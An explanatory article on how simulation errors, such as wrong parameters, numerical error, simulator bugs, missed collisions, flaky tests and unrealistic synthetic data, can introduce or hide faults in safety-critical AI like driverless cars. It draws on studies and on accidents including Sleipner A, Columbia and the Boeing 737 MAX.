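# Simulation errors as a safety hazard in safety-critical AI

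## What simulation does in building and approving safety-critical AI

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include driverless cars, flight-control functions and some medical devices. Many of these systems now contain AI components that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers. Developers rely heavily on simulation, using computer models of the road, the air or the patient's body both to build these systems and to show that they are safe enough to release.

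No simulation matches the world exactly, and most mismatches do no harm. A virtual tree with the wrong shade of bark will rarely change how a car brakes. A mismatch becomes a *simulation error* when it matters to how someone uses the result. The error can occur anywhere in the *simulation toolchain*, which includes the simulator, its models and parameters, the scenarios, the interfaces and the software that scores each run.

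### One car from design to approval

Most of the published evidence comes from cars. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within the system's *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions its makers designed it for. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, by day and night, in rain but not snow.

Engineers can use simulation before they choose a car's sensors. *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh, Hari and colleagues, 2021) describes ways to work backwards from simulated driving scenarios to the accuracy that the car's perception needs. For example, engineers can increase the error in the simulated car's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead until it brakes too late and crashes, then require the real car's error to stay below that level. If the virtual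 brakes are stronger than the real ones, the requirement will be too loose.

Simulation can then help train the AI. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo divides its AI into a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic that evaluates driving. The Critic flags poor behaviour in records of real trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data for the Driver. The Driver also trains inside the Simulator by reinforcement learning, in which it acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that earned rewards.

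The same tools also help Waymo decide which version of its software to release. Waymo tests each improvement in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fix works, and releases the new Driver only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" through its safety framework. Engineers can also replay a recorded trip with a different action, for example to check whether a car that yielded could safely have driven on (Waymo, 2026). The company reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions in virtual worlds.

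Manufacturers also use simulation when they seek approval. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must support their claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The European Union's approval rules, available on its legal database EUR-Lex, also include criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains. The assessor's check on the manufacturer may be virtual too, according to a draft explanation of the UN rules summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. If the assessor used the manufacturer's toolchain, the check would be subject to the same simulation errors.

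Under the UN rules, all of this goes into a *safety case*, which the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. One small part of a safety case might be the claim that the car gives way to pedestrians at crossings without signals, supported by 10,000 simulated crossings, 50 on a test track and a year of road records.

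### Why road testing is not enough

The obvious alternative to simulation is to drive the car on real roads and count the crashes, but fatal crashes are rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a car would have to drive for this method to work.

Their simplest calculation assumes that the car never fails during the test. If each mile carries a probability F of a fatal failure, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than F, testers must drive until a car exactly that bad would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

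n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Using that rate for F gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far, and a single death during the test would lengthen it.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing with 95% confidence that a car has a fatality rate 20% lower than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are more common than deaths, so showing a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take far less driving, 161 million miles.

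Fleets have grown since 2016, when Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo's nearly 200 million miles are enough to draw some conclusions about injuries, and the company claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. That distance is still less than the lowest estimate of what is needed to draw conclusions about deaths. The miles were also driven on public streets without a human driver, although the safety evidence was supposed to come before that step. Waymo keeps retraining the Driver, so the miles come from different versions of it. How much an old version's record can be used as evidence about a new one depends on how similar they are, and that similarity also has to be demonstrated.

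Software changes therefore keep creating a need for new evidence. Society requires much less evidence from human drivers, who get a licence after a short test of basic skills. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a committee of the US Congress that a similar road test could show that an automated car has basic driving skills, but not how safe it is. She also compared cars that learn on public roads to teenage drivers, who need experience to become good and endanger other people while they get it.

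Simulation lets developers test situations that are too dangerous to stage near people, or so rare that test teams almost never encounter them. Waymo's simulations include a truck facing the wrong way across the road, a flooded street, a tornado and an elephant. A developer can simulate the wrong-way truck a thousand times overnight, with small changes of speed and position, and repeat the same cases after the next software update. Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that could supplement road driving, but add that uncertainty will remain even with these methods.

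### Kinds of simulated test

*Verification* checks that a product meets its specification, and *validation* checks that it does what its users need in the real world. If the specification requires a car's brakes to engage within a fifth of a second of a command, timing them is verification. Testing whether the car stops for a child who runs out between parked vans is validation. Both checks also apply to simulators. A simulator can pass verification because its code solves the equations for tyre grip correctly, yet fail validation because those equations describe a dry road when the real one is wet.

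Tests also differ in whether the system's actions affect its later inputs. In *open-loop* testing, the inputs are fixed in advance, as when engineers run an image recogniser over a folder of stored photographs. In *closed-loop* simulation, what the system does changes what it senses next. If the car brakes, the van ahead looks smaller in the next camera frame than it otherwise would, and the car responds to that frame. A small misjudgement that would count as one error in an open-loop test can, in closed-loop simulation, grow over several seconds into a collision or shrink as the car corrects itself.

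Closed-loop tests mix real and simulated parts in different proportions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies of the subject and distinguishes four common set-ups. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Set-up | What is real and what is simulated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | The driving logic and its surroundings are both computational models | A draft lane-keeping rule steers a mathematical car along a mathematical road |
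| Software-in-the-loop | The ADS software drives in a simulated environment | The robotaxi's driving program reads virtual camera images on an office computer |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Physical hardware receives simulated inputs | The car's brake controller sits on a bench and gets signals from virtual wheels |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A physical vehicle drives in a partly or fully virtual environment | A car on an empty track brakes for a pedestrian who exists only in software |

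The labels are loose, so the details of an experiment matter more than its label. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a label does not establish which components are simulated in a given experiment. *Using simulation*, by Ryan, Fetcher and Imai, describes tests of a golf cart whose acceleration control combined an image recogniser with distance readings from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The team tested the cart in a fully virtual environment and also on rollers in a laboratory, with panels showing a person or a car in front of it. They classed the roller test as hardware-in-the-loop, although a whole physical vehicle was used.

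Both set-ups had problems that nobody had planned for. The virtual lidar ran too slowly, so the team kept only the 15 degrees to either side of straight ahead. The simulator could process only about 57 seconds of driving in each minute, and the lag accumulated. The timing also varied between tests, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. That undermines regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after a change to see whether it broke anything, because a different result might come from the new software or from the simulator's timing. The laboratory test was unrealistic even though it used physical equipment. The room was too short for realistic distances, so the team scaled them down, and the cart's vision sensors, which had been fairly accurate at the originally specified distances, gave widely varying readings.

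The *reality gap* is the difference between a simulated execution or observation and its real counterpart. Lambertenghi and colleagues illustrate it with a camera recording beside a simulation of a comparable scene. The two differ in the general look of the image, the vehicle model, the road markings and the road users, though they point out that these differences may or may not change what the car does. Under University of York guidance, also titled *Using simulation*, how closely a simulation must match reality depends on its purpose. A simulation of the sensing functions needs close agreement with raw sensor data and an accurate model of environmental effects, but not a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. The narrowed lidar on the golf cart fits this rule. The team judged that narrowing it had no effect on the cases they were running, but it would have been a serious simulation error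 in a case with a cyclist coming from the side.

### Introducing a fault and hiding one

Developers use simulation both to design the car and to test it. In design, they use it to set requirements, produce training data and train the controller, and a simulation error at this stage can introduce a fault into the system. When they use simulation to judge a system that already exists, an error can hide a fault. Choosing between versions is part of both design and testing, because a wrong test result can lead developers to build on the worse version.

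If the pedestrians in a simulator always stop at the kerb when a car approaches, a controller trained there learns the dangerous habit of not slowing down near people on the pavement, because slowing takes time and never prevents a collision. If another team's controller was trained elsewhere and has the same habit for an unrelated reason, it will still pass a test in this simulator.

If a developer trains and tests a system in the same simulator, a simulator error that causes a fault in training also hides it in testing. The developer can reduce this danger by testing with something that does not share the simulator's errors. Waymo builds its Driver, Simulator and Critic from the same underlying AI model, so their mistakes may not be fully independent. It also has checks outside these three components, including separate software on the car that verifies each planned path. Waymo writes that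 no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when fully in charge of the driving.

The simulator does not go into the car, but its errors reach the road through the trained controller and the decision to release it. These errors can cause the car to hit a pedestrian. Inspecting the finished product may not reveal them, because the controller can be running exactly as its developers trained it. Engineers therefore ask whether they can trust the simulator as well as the product, and they have procedures for this called tool qualification.

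On the test side, each run ends in a *verdict*, a pass or a fail. Setting the simulated verdict against the one that the same test would give in reality produces four combinations:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | Correct pass | **False confidence** |
| **Fails in simulation** | **False alarm** | Correct fail |

Lambertenghi and colleagues call the two kinds of disagreement *false confidence* and *false alarm*. False confidence is the more direct danger, because nothing prompts anyone to look further. A false alarm does prompt an engineer to investigate, but the defect is in the simulator rather than the car. If nobody recognises this, a false alarm can also do harm. For example, a team whose car slides off a virtual bend because the simulated road is too slippery may retune steering that was already right.

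A high rate of agreement between simulation and reality can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose a car would fail 10 of 1,000 scenarios in reality. A simulator that showed the car passing all 1,000 would be right 99% of the time but miss every failure. The useful figure is the share of real failures that the simulator catches. Developers can learn it only from paired tests, which run the same system through the same scenario both in simulation and physically.

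## The errors a simulator can contain, and accidents in which a wrong model was trusted

A driving simulator combines several models, and any of them can be wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated. The errors in the table are illustrative.

| Part | What it covers | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The road, its markings and the weather | A wet road has the grip of a dry one |
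| Actors | Other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists | Every driver behind the car keeps a safe distance |
| Perception | The sensors and what they pass to the driving software | Low sun never dazzles the virtual camera |
| Localisation | The car's estimate of its own position and motion | The car knows its exact position even in a tunnel |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes, throttle and the car's movement | The brakes reach full force instantly |
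| Control hardware | The computer that runs the driving software | The office computer responds faster than the one in the car |

Most of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped try to reduce the reality gap, mainly in scenarios, actors and perception. Other parts of the simulator get less attention, although an error in the simulated brakes can change a test result as easily as an error in the camera image.

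An error in any of these parts can occur because someone left out a physical effect, entered a wrong number or made a mistake in the code. The cause largely determines whether the simulator's user is likely to notice the error.

### Missing effects and wrong parameters

Every simulator leaves out some physics, often on purpose, because a simpler model runs faster. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware Mini, an open-source driving program, in a detailed simulator and a simple one. The detailed one was CARLA, a free simulator widely used in research. It generated lidar readings for the program to interpret and modelled the car as a solid body with forces acting on it. The simple one gave the program the true position of every obstacle and modelled the car as a bicycle, with one wheel at the front and one at the back. Emergency-braking tests ran 1.8 times as fast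 in the simple simulator.

If the program sometimes fails to recognise a pedestrian in lidar data, that fault cannot appear in the simple simulator, where the program never has to recognise anyone. Sorokin and colleagues warn that tests with such simplifications can miss failures that depend on realistic perception or physics. The engineer who chose the simple simulator knows what it leaves out, but a manager who later sees only a list of passed tests may not know.

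A wrong parameter is a wrong number in a correct equation. A car that brakes steadily from speed v with deceleration a stops after a distance

d = v² / 2a

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) stops in 25 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road. If the real road is wet and allows only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres. A simulator that used the dry-road figure would show the car stopping safely in front of a pedestrian 30 metres away, whom the real car would hit. The simulation would look normal, so the user would have to measure braking on the real road to find the mistake.

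### Numerical error

A simulator can have the right equations and parameters and still produce a wrong answer, because computers usually calculate motion in small time steps. In the braking example, suppose the simulator reduces the car's speed at each step and then moves the car at that reduced speed for the whole step. The simulated car stops after 20 metres instead of 25 if each step is half a second, and after 24.5 metres if each step is a twentieth of a second.

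Numerical error is easier to find than a wrong parameter because finding it requires no real-world measurement. The user can shorten the simulation's time step and see whether the answer changes. But shorter steps take more computing time, and a user who sees a plausible stopping distance has little reason to check it.

### Bugs in the simulator

Simulators are large programs and contain bugs like any other. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) examines 885 bugs in software for AI-controlled robots. Of these, 657 concerned functions specific to such robots, and 230 of the 657 were in simulation, more than in perception, interaction or control. The study links the simulation bugs to the difficulty of modelling fluids and soft bodies. These counts do not show how many bugs remain undiscovered, or how often a bug changed a test result.

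Many of these mistakes do not stop the program. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied failures in physics engines, the software that calculates how virtual objects move and collide. They collected 500 video clips of physics failures and sorted them into 17 kinds. Violations of gravity, such as a police car hovering above a city street, made up 40%, and collision failures made up 13.2%. They also tested automatic methods for detecting such failures on a set of clips, half of which contained one. The most accurate method correctly judged whether a clip contained a failure 69.2% of the time.

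The clips came from video games, mostly through YouTube and Reddit, so they cannot show how common these failures are in safety simulators. They also favour failures that players found striking. A virtual car with slightly too little weight on its front wheels would steer wrongly but look normal, so players would not post a video of it.

A bug in the scoring software can do harm even when the physics is right. Many automated test methods rely on the simulator's collision detector, which reports when the car has hit something. *DriveFuzz* (2022), an early automated search for driving faults, found 34 bugs, 31 in two driving systems and three in the CARLA simulator. The collision check helped to find 76% of the 34.

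In *ICSFuzz*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) later tested the collision detector in CARLA 0.9.13. They started with scenes that produced a reported crash, such as a car rear-ending a slower one, and changed the distance, speed and angle in small steps. After each run, they checked the two objects' positions independently of the detector and counted a missed collision if the three-dimensional boxes around the objects overlapped but the detector had reported nothing.

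In 36 hours they found 473 missed collisions of 10 types, all of which CARLA's developers confirmed. In one type, the corner of a car hits the rear wheel of a bicycle and the bicycle falls over, but neither vehicle reports a collision. In others, the car grazed or knocked down a pedestrian. The detector generally missed more collisions when the car struck at an angle than when it hit squarely. In the worst category, it missed a collision in about 41% of the scenarios they tried.

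Fu and colleagues designed their search to find these cases, so their percentage is not the error rate of an ordinary test programme. When they added the same position check to *DriveFuzz*, which starts from normal driving, it found only 12 cases in the same time. But even one missed collision can let a driving system pass a test in which it hit a cyclist. An engineer would notice only by checking the positions or watching the replay, and nobody watches thousands of replays from an overnight run.

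### Timing and interface faults

A simulator often connects separate programs for the traffic, the car, the sensors and the driving software. These programs must use consistent units, directions and times. If a camera image reaches the driving software a tenth of a second late, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has moved 2 metres by the time the image arrives. Simulated tests can show failures that the real car would not have if the delay exists only in the simulator, or miss real failures if it exists only in the car.

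The lagging simulator in the golf-cart tests had a timing fault of this sort. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin describe another timing fault in some simulators, which schedule tasks by the computer's clock instead of the simulation's clock. One machine may need ten seconds to simulate a second of driving and another only two. The same test can therefore run differently on the two machines, and a team that always uses one machine may never notice.

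Engineers also have to change interfaces when they move a driving system to a new simulator. Osikowicz and colleagues used different driving systems in the two simulators they studied, because the sensor models, data formats and connections were too different to move one system across without substantial changes. Each change gives engineers a chance to make a mistake. Reversing left and right is an obvious mistake because the car leaves the road at once, but a car with its lidar placed 20 centimetres too far forward may drive well enough to pass its tests.

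### Non-determinism and flaky tests

A *deterministic* simulator gives the same result every time it runs the same test. Some simulators include randomness by design. For instance, a virtual lidar may drop weak readings at random, or simulated drivers may change lanes at random times. Developers can still repeat such a test exactly by fixing the *seed*, a number that determines the sequence of random choices.

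Other variation is accidental. Simulators run many tasks at once, and the order in which they finish can change. Computers also round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. After several seconds of driving, a tiny difference can change the gap between two cars. Engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though neither the test nor the software has changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and tasks running at once as sources of variation in simulators that engineers had expected to be deterministic.

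Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often this happens. They ran random tests ten times each in CARLA and in BeamNG, another driving simulator. Four of their five set-ups had the same requirements: stay in lane, keep a safe distance from other vehicles, keep a safe distance from the pavement and fixed objects, and reach the destination in time. The fifth checked only lane-keeping on an empty road. The table gives the share of tests whose verdict changed between runs, with a range where the share depended on the requirement.

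| Driving system | Simulator | Tests | Tests with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in controller | CARLA | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| Pylot, which combines several neural networks | CARLA | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| Transfuser, a single neural network | CARLA | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG's built-in driver | BeamNG | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG's built-in driver, empty road | BeamNG | 1,000 | 1% |

The driving system and the difficulty of the test evidently matter, as does the simulator. The verdict on whether BeamNG's driver kept its distance from other vehicles changed in 74% of tests, but on the empty road, where only lane-keeping counted, the verdict changed in 1%. These results are from 2023, and developers have since released newer versions of the software.

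In a more recent study, Osikowicz and colleagues used CARLA version 0.9.15 to run a newer version of Transfuser ten times on each of 220 short routes. Each route had one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. The results varied on 96 routes (43.6%), and 46 of those produced three or more different results. Their definition of a flaky route covers more than changes between pass and fail. A route would count if the car ran one red light in one run and two in the next, even though it failed both times. The share of routes that changed between pass and fail could therefore be lower.

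Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most. On one route, a car in the next lane cut in front of the test car. In one run, the other car accelerated first and caused a severe crash that ended the trip. In another, it stayed slightly behind, and the test car finished the route after a lighter collision. Osikowicz and colleagues mention a known fault in this version's collision detector, which may account for some of the variation.

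To find where the differences began, they compared pairs of runs step by step, recording what the driving system sensed and how it responded. Runs differed on all 220 routes, and on 217 of them the difference appeared within the system's first three observations. This suggests that most of the differences start when CARLA sets up the scene, so fixing that stage could make its tests much more repeatable.

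They also report that the similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 seconds. The runs were more alike than this figure makes them seem, because it is the product of the similarity scores for every observation and action. Twelve seconds contain about 480 of these, so an average score of 99.5% would bring the product down to about 10%. The changed test results are better evidence that the variation matters.

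The same researchers found almost no flakiness in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, where results varied in 3 of 1,000 scenarios. They used a different driving system and simpler scenes, without pedestrians or cyclists, so the difference between the two figures can't be attributed to the simulators alone. Repeatable results can also be inaccurate, since a simulator with the wrong braking parameter can give the same wrong stopping distance in every run.

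Flakiness can hide a fault when each test is run only once. In 1,000 random tests of Pylot, Amini and colleagues found no lane-keeping failures when they ran each test once. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, they found 12, and failures to keep a safe distance from other vehicles rose from 19 to 66. Even ten runs can miss a failure. If a test fails in one run out of ten on average, the chance of missing the failure is 90% with a single run and still 35% with ten (0.9¹⁰).

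*SDC-Scissor* is a tool for choosing simulated driving tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of test cases were flaky, and that the researchers discarded them when they built their dataset. Discarding flaky tests makes the remaining results more consistent, but it can also remove scenarios in which the car only just avoids a crash, because small differences can change their result from pass to fail.

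Amini and colleagues argue against throwing flaky tests away. They watched videos of 40 and found only one that showed something physically impossible: the streets vanished and the car was no longer on the ground. In eight others the car suddenly began to spin. Most of the rest showed ordinary driving with details that varied between runs, such as whether the car hit another vehicle. Any of these could point to a real fault in the driving system.

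Their argument is persuasive, since two real trips through the same junction would also differ. But the share of simulated runs that end in a crash does not estimate the real chance of a crash, because the accidental variation between runs comes from rounding and the order of computer tasks, while real variation comes from drivers, weather and worn tyres. Lambertenghi and colleagues also treat flakiness as separate from the reality gap, though it makes the gap harder to measure. If a simulated test gives different results each time it is run, comparing just one of them with reality may mislead an engineer.

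Users can test for flakiness. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before an experiment, which would take about 25 hours at five minutes per run. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to flag likely flaky tests after a single run, so that engineers can repeat only those. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead uses several simulators, on the reasoning that a result is less likely to be flaky if they agree on it.

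### Unrealistic road users and scenarios

A simulator can have accurate physics and bug-free software but still contain people who behave unrealistically. For example, in the set-ups that Amini and colleagues used, pedestrians only stood on the pavement. This was enough for their study of flakiness, but those tests could not show how a car responds to someone crossing the road. A user can see a limit like this in the test description. It is harder to notice that simulated drivers always leave a large gap, or that cyclists never swerve around a pothole, because each run looks believable.

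Sometimes the simulator does not create the scene the user requested. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it actually places in the simulation. An engineer might request 100 pedestrians, get 60 and report a test in a crowded street. If the car performed well, it would have done so in an easier test than the one reported. Counting the pedestrians in the running simulation would reveal the mistake.

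### Use outside the validity domain

A model's *validity domain* is the range of conditions in which someone has shown it to be accurate enough for a stated use. A tyre model based on measurements between 5 and 30 degrees Celsius may be excellent on a spring day but wrong on ice. If a user enters −10 degrees, the program still returns a stopping distance, with as many decimal places as any other result. Unless its developers have built in a warning, only the documentation shows that this temperature is outside the validity domain.

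Unlike the errors above, this one can occur even when the model itself contains no mistake, because someone has used it under conditions that its supporting evidence does not cover. Each model in a simulator has its own limits, so a scenario can be within the limits of the camera model but outside those of the brake model.

### Sleipner A

Engineers trusted wrong models long before they used AI, and accident investigations show how the resulting errors combined with other failures. Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform, was to stand on a hollow concrete base. On 23 August 1991 the base sank in a Norwegian fjord while its builders were lowering it into the water for a test. Nobody died, but the base was destroyed.

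The base was made of large round cells. Seawater could enter the small triangular spaces where three cells met, so the walls around those spaces had to withstand its pressure. One of these walls gave way, and water flowed in faster than the pumps could remove it.

The designers had used finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each, but their division was too crude around the triangular spaces. Investigators at SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, found that the analysis had underestimated the shear forces there by 47%. Shear forces push neighbouring parts of a wall in opposite directions. A more careful calculation after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual depth of about 65 metres.

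This numerical error went directly into the design, as an error in simulated training can go into a controller. The steel reinforcement was also poorly anchored at the critical point, and SINTEF attributed the failure to the two faults together. Better-anchored steel might have held the wall despite the wrong calculation. A finer division in the original analysis could have exposed the numerical error before anyone poured concrete.

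### Crater and the loss of Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessed the damage using several tools, including Crater, a formula that estimated how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles. The formula was based on tests with small projectiles. A slide in the engineers' briefing gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests.

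The Crater formula predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests and did not account for the tile's denser lower layer. But those tests had used small debris, so they could not show whether Crater would also overestimate the damage from a much larger piece.

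The fatal damage was to one of the reinforced carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, which the foam had broken, and not to the tiles. The engineers had used a separate method for these panels, based on ice impacts, and reasoned that foam would do less harm because it was less dense than ice. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators later fired a block of foam at a panel of the same kind and made a hole about 16 inches across.

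Foam made the hole, but the models contributed to the conclusion that the strike had not endangered the shuttle. NASA had grown used to foam falling off during launches, and its managers did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. Pictures might have corrected the analysis, though it is uncertain whether a rescue or repair would have succeeded. The slide included a warning that the conditions were far outside the test data, but this did not change the decision.

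### The Boeing 737 MAX simulators

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI. Simulators were involved in two ways.

Boeing used a flight simulator during the aircraft's development to check how pilots would handle an unwanted MCAS activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that these tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. In the real aircraft, the same fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots in the simulator faced a simpler emergency than the pilots who crashed. The error was in the scenario, and even a perfect model of the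 aerodynamics would not have corrected it.

In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that software in simulators used to train airline pilots could not reproduce some flight conditions, and said it had corrected the problem. The software had omitted or misrepresented the force needed to turn the hand wheel that adjusts the aircraft's tail. That force can become very large at high speed, and a pilot who had never turned the wheel in a real emergency would have had no way of noticing the error.

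The scenario error is easier to connect with the crashes, because it supported Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the first crash, including wrong assumptions about the crew's response, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, and the lack of information about MCAS in pilots' manuals. The training simulators probably mattered less, since regulators had not required pilots who already flew the older 737 to train in a MAX simulator.

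### Accidents involving AI

No published investigation appears to have identified a simulation error as a cause of an accident involving an AI system. The closest claim comes from Fu and colleagues, who write that several driverless cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, crashed because simulators had failed to report collisions. They cite one 2023 news article about who is responsible for driverless cars in hit-and-run crashes, which is weak support for a claim about the cause.

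The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that simulation errors have done no harm. Road crash investigators usually start with the vehicle, its recordings and the scene. The simulator is on the developer's computers and may have changed several times since it was used to train or test the car. Investigators cannot check what it got wrong unless they obtain the version that was used, with its settings and scenarios.

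Even with the old simulator, investigators would have to show that the error affected the outcome. For a training error, they could retrain the system in a corrected simulator and see whether the dangerous behaviour disappears. Retraining can also change other behaviour, so a single comparison may not be enough. For a testing error, they would have to show that the system would have failed an accurate test and that the developer would then have delayed the release or fixed the fault. If the test gives inconsistent results, one new run is weak evidence either way.

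The Sleipner investigators could trace the thickness of a wall to one wrong number. They could repeat the calculation with the structure divided more finely and compare the predicted depth of failure with the real one. A neural network's failure is harder to trace because its behaviour comes from millions of training examples, some real and some simulated. An investigator may find that a car braked late without being able to show which examples caused it to.

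## How errors in simulated training get into the AI system

The designers of Sleipner A used a wrong force from a simulation and drew a wall that was too weak. Simulated training can put an error into an AI system in a similar way, but the error doesn't appear in a drawing. It is spread over the network's *weights*, the thousands or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

How a simulation error gets into the AI system depends on the kind of training. In supervised learning, the system learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and a simulator can supply both the examples and the labels. In reinforcement learning, the simulator determines which actions earn a reward.

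### Supervised learning on synthetic data

*Synthetic data* are sensor readings, labels or records that come from a model instead of a measurement. They are cheap to label because the software that draws a cyclist already records which pixels belong to the cyclist. Jadon, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RealDriveSim* that some labels, such as the path of an object hidden behind another, are nearly impossible to add to real footage.

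When a developer trains a pedestrian detector on synthetic images, the training program gives the network an image, compares its answer with the label, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After millions of repetitions, the network relies on whatever features best predict the labels. These can include artifacts of the rendering software as well as features of real pedestrians, because the training procedure doesn't distinguish between them.

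If the simulation software draws people separately and then places them on a background, every virtual pedestrian may have an unnaturally clean edge. In training, that edge is a more dependable clue than the shape of a person, who may be sitting, bending or pushing a pram, so the detector learns to rely on the edge most. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. On a real road, movement and rain blur the edge, and the detector loses its main clue.

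Synthetic images differ from photographs in ways that could support such shortcuts. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding that fine detail varies less in synthetic images than in real ones, probably because virtual surfaces have simpler textures.

Leaving out sensor noise causes a related problem. Real lidar often gets no reading from a dark or wet surface, so parts of a car can be missing from the data. If virtual lidar always returns a complete car, the network never has to recognise an incomplete one. Simulated labels can also include objects that no sensor could detect. For example, a simulator may label a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a van. Training then penalises the network for failing to report the pedestrian, and the network can reduce that penalty only by guessing from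 the surroundings.

A network also learns how common different objects are in its training data. Suppose a pedestrian at the roadside is five times as likely as a bush to appear as a certain blurred shape. On a street with equal numbers of both, the chance that the shape is a pedestrian is 5/6, or 83%. On simulated streets with 50 bushes for every pedestrian, the chance is 5/55, or 9%. A detector trained on those simulated streets could dismiss such a shape outside a school, even though it is probably a child.

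In the extreme case, the simulator leaves out a kind of object altogether. SHIFT, a synthetic driving dataset made with CARLA, covers only 12 of the 19 object classes that researchers commonly use to score street images. When Jadon and colleagues trained a detector on SHIFT and tested it on real street scenes, it scored 39.8 out of 100 for pedestrians and zero for riders.

### Tests on real data

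Researchers can measure the harm from these differences by training the same kind of network on synthetic, real and mixed data and testing each version on real data. Jadon and colleagues did this with RealDriveSim, a synthetic dataset of 133,780 frames in 6,689 short sequences. The networks used lidar data to draw a three-dimensional box around each car and, in a separate task, to label every lidar point as road, car, person and so on. Each task is scored from 0 to 100.

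| Task and real test set | Real data only | Synthetic data only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around cars, KITTI | 76.2 | 16.5 | 76.8 |
| Labelling points, SemanticKITTI | 60.3 | 28.2 | 63.1 |
| Labelling points, SemanticPOSS | 50.6 | 34.8 | 58.3 |

Synthetic data alone gave much worse results than real data, but adding it to real data gave small to moderate improvements. Several of the researchers worked for Parallel Domain, the company whose simulator generated the dataset, so they had no obvious reason to make the synthetic-only scores look bad. Mixing an older synthetic dataset, PreSIL, with real data slightly lowered the score on the car task, from 76.2 to 75.2.

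The car detector trained only on synthetic data could still detect cars. It scored 67.7 on a looser measure that combines the car's outline in the image with the direction it faces, against 89.3 for the version trained on real data. Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from errors in the size and position of the box. These errors are serious for a car that must stop behind another one, because the box gives the distance between them.

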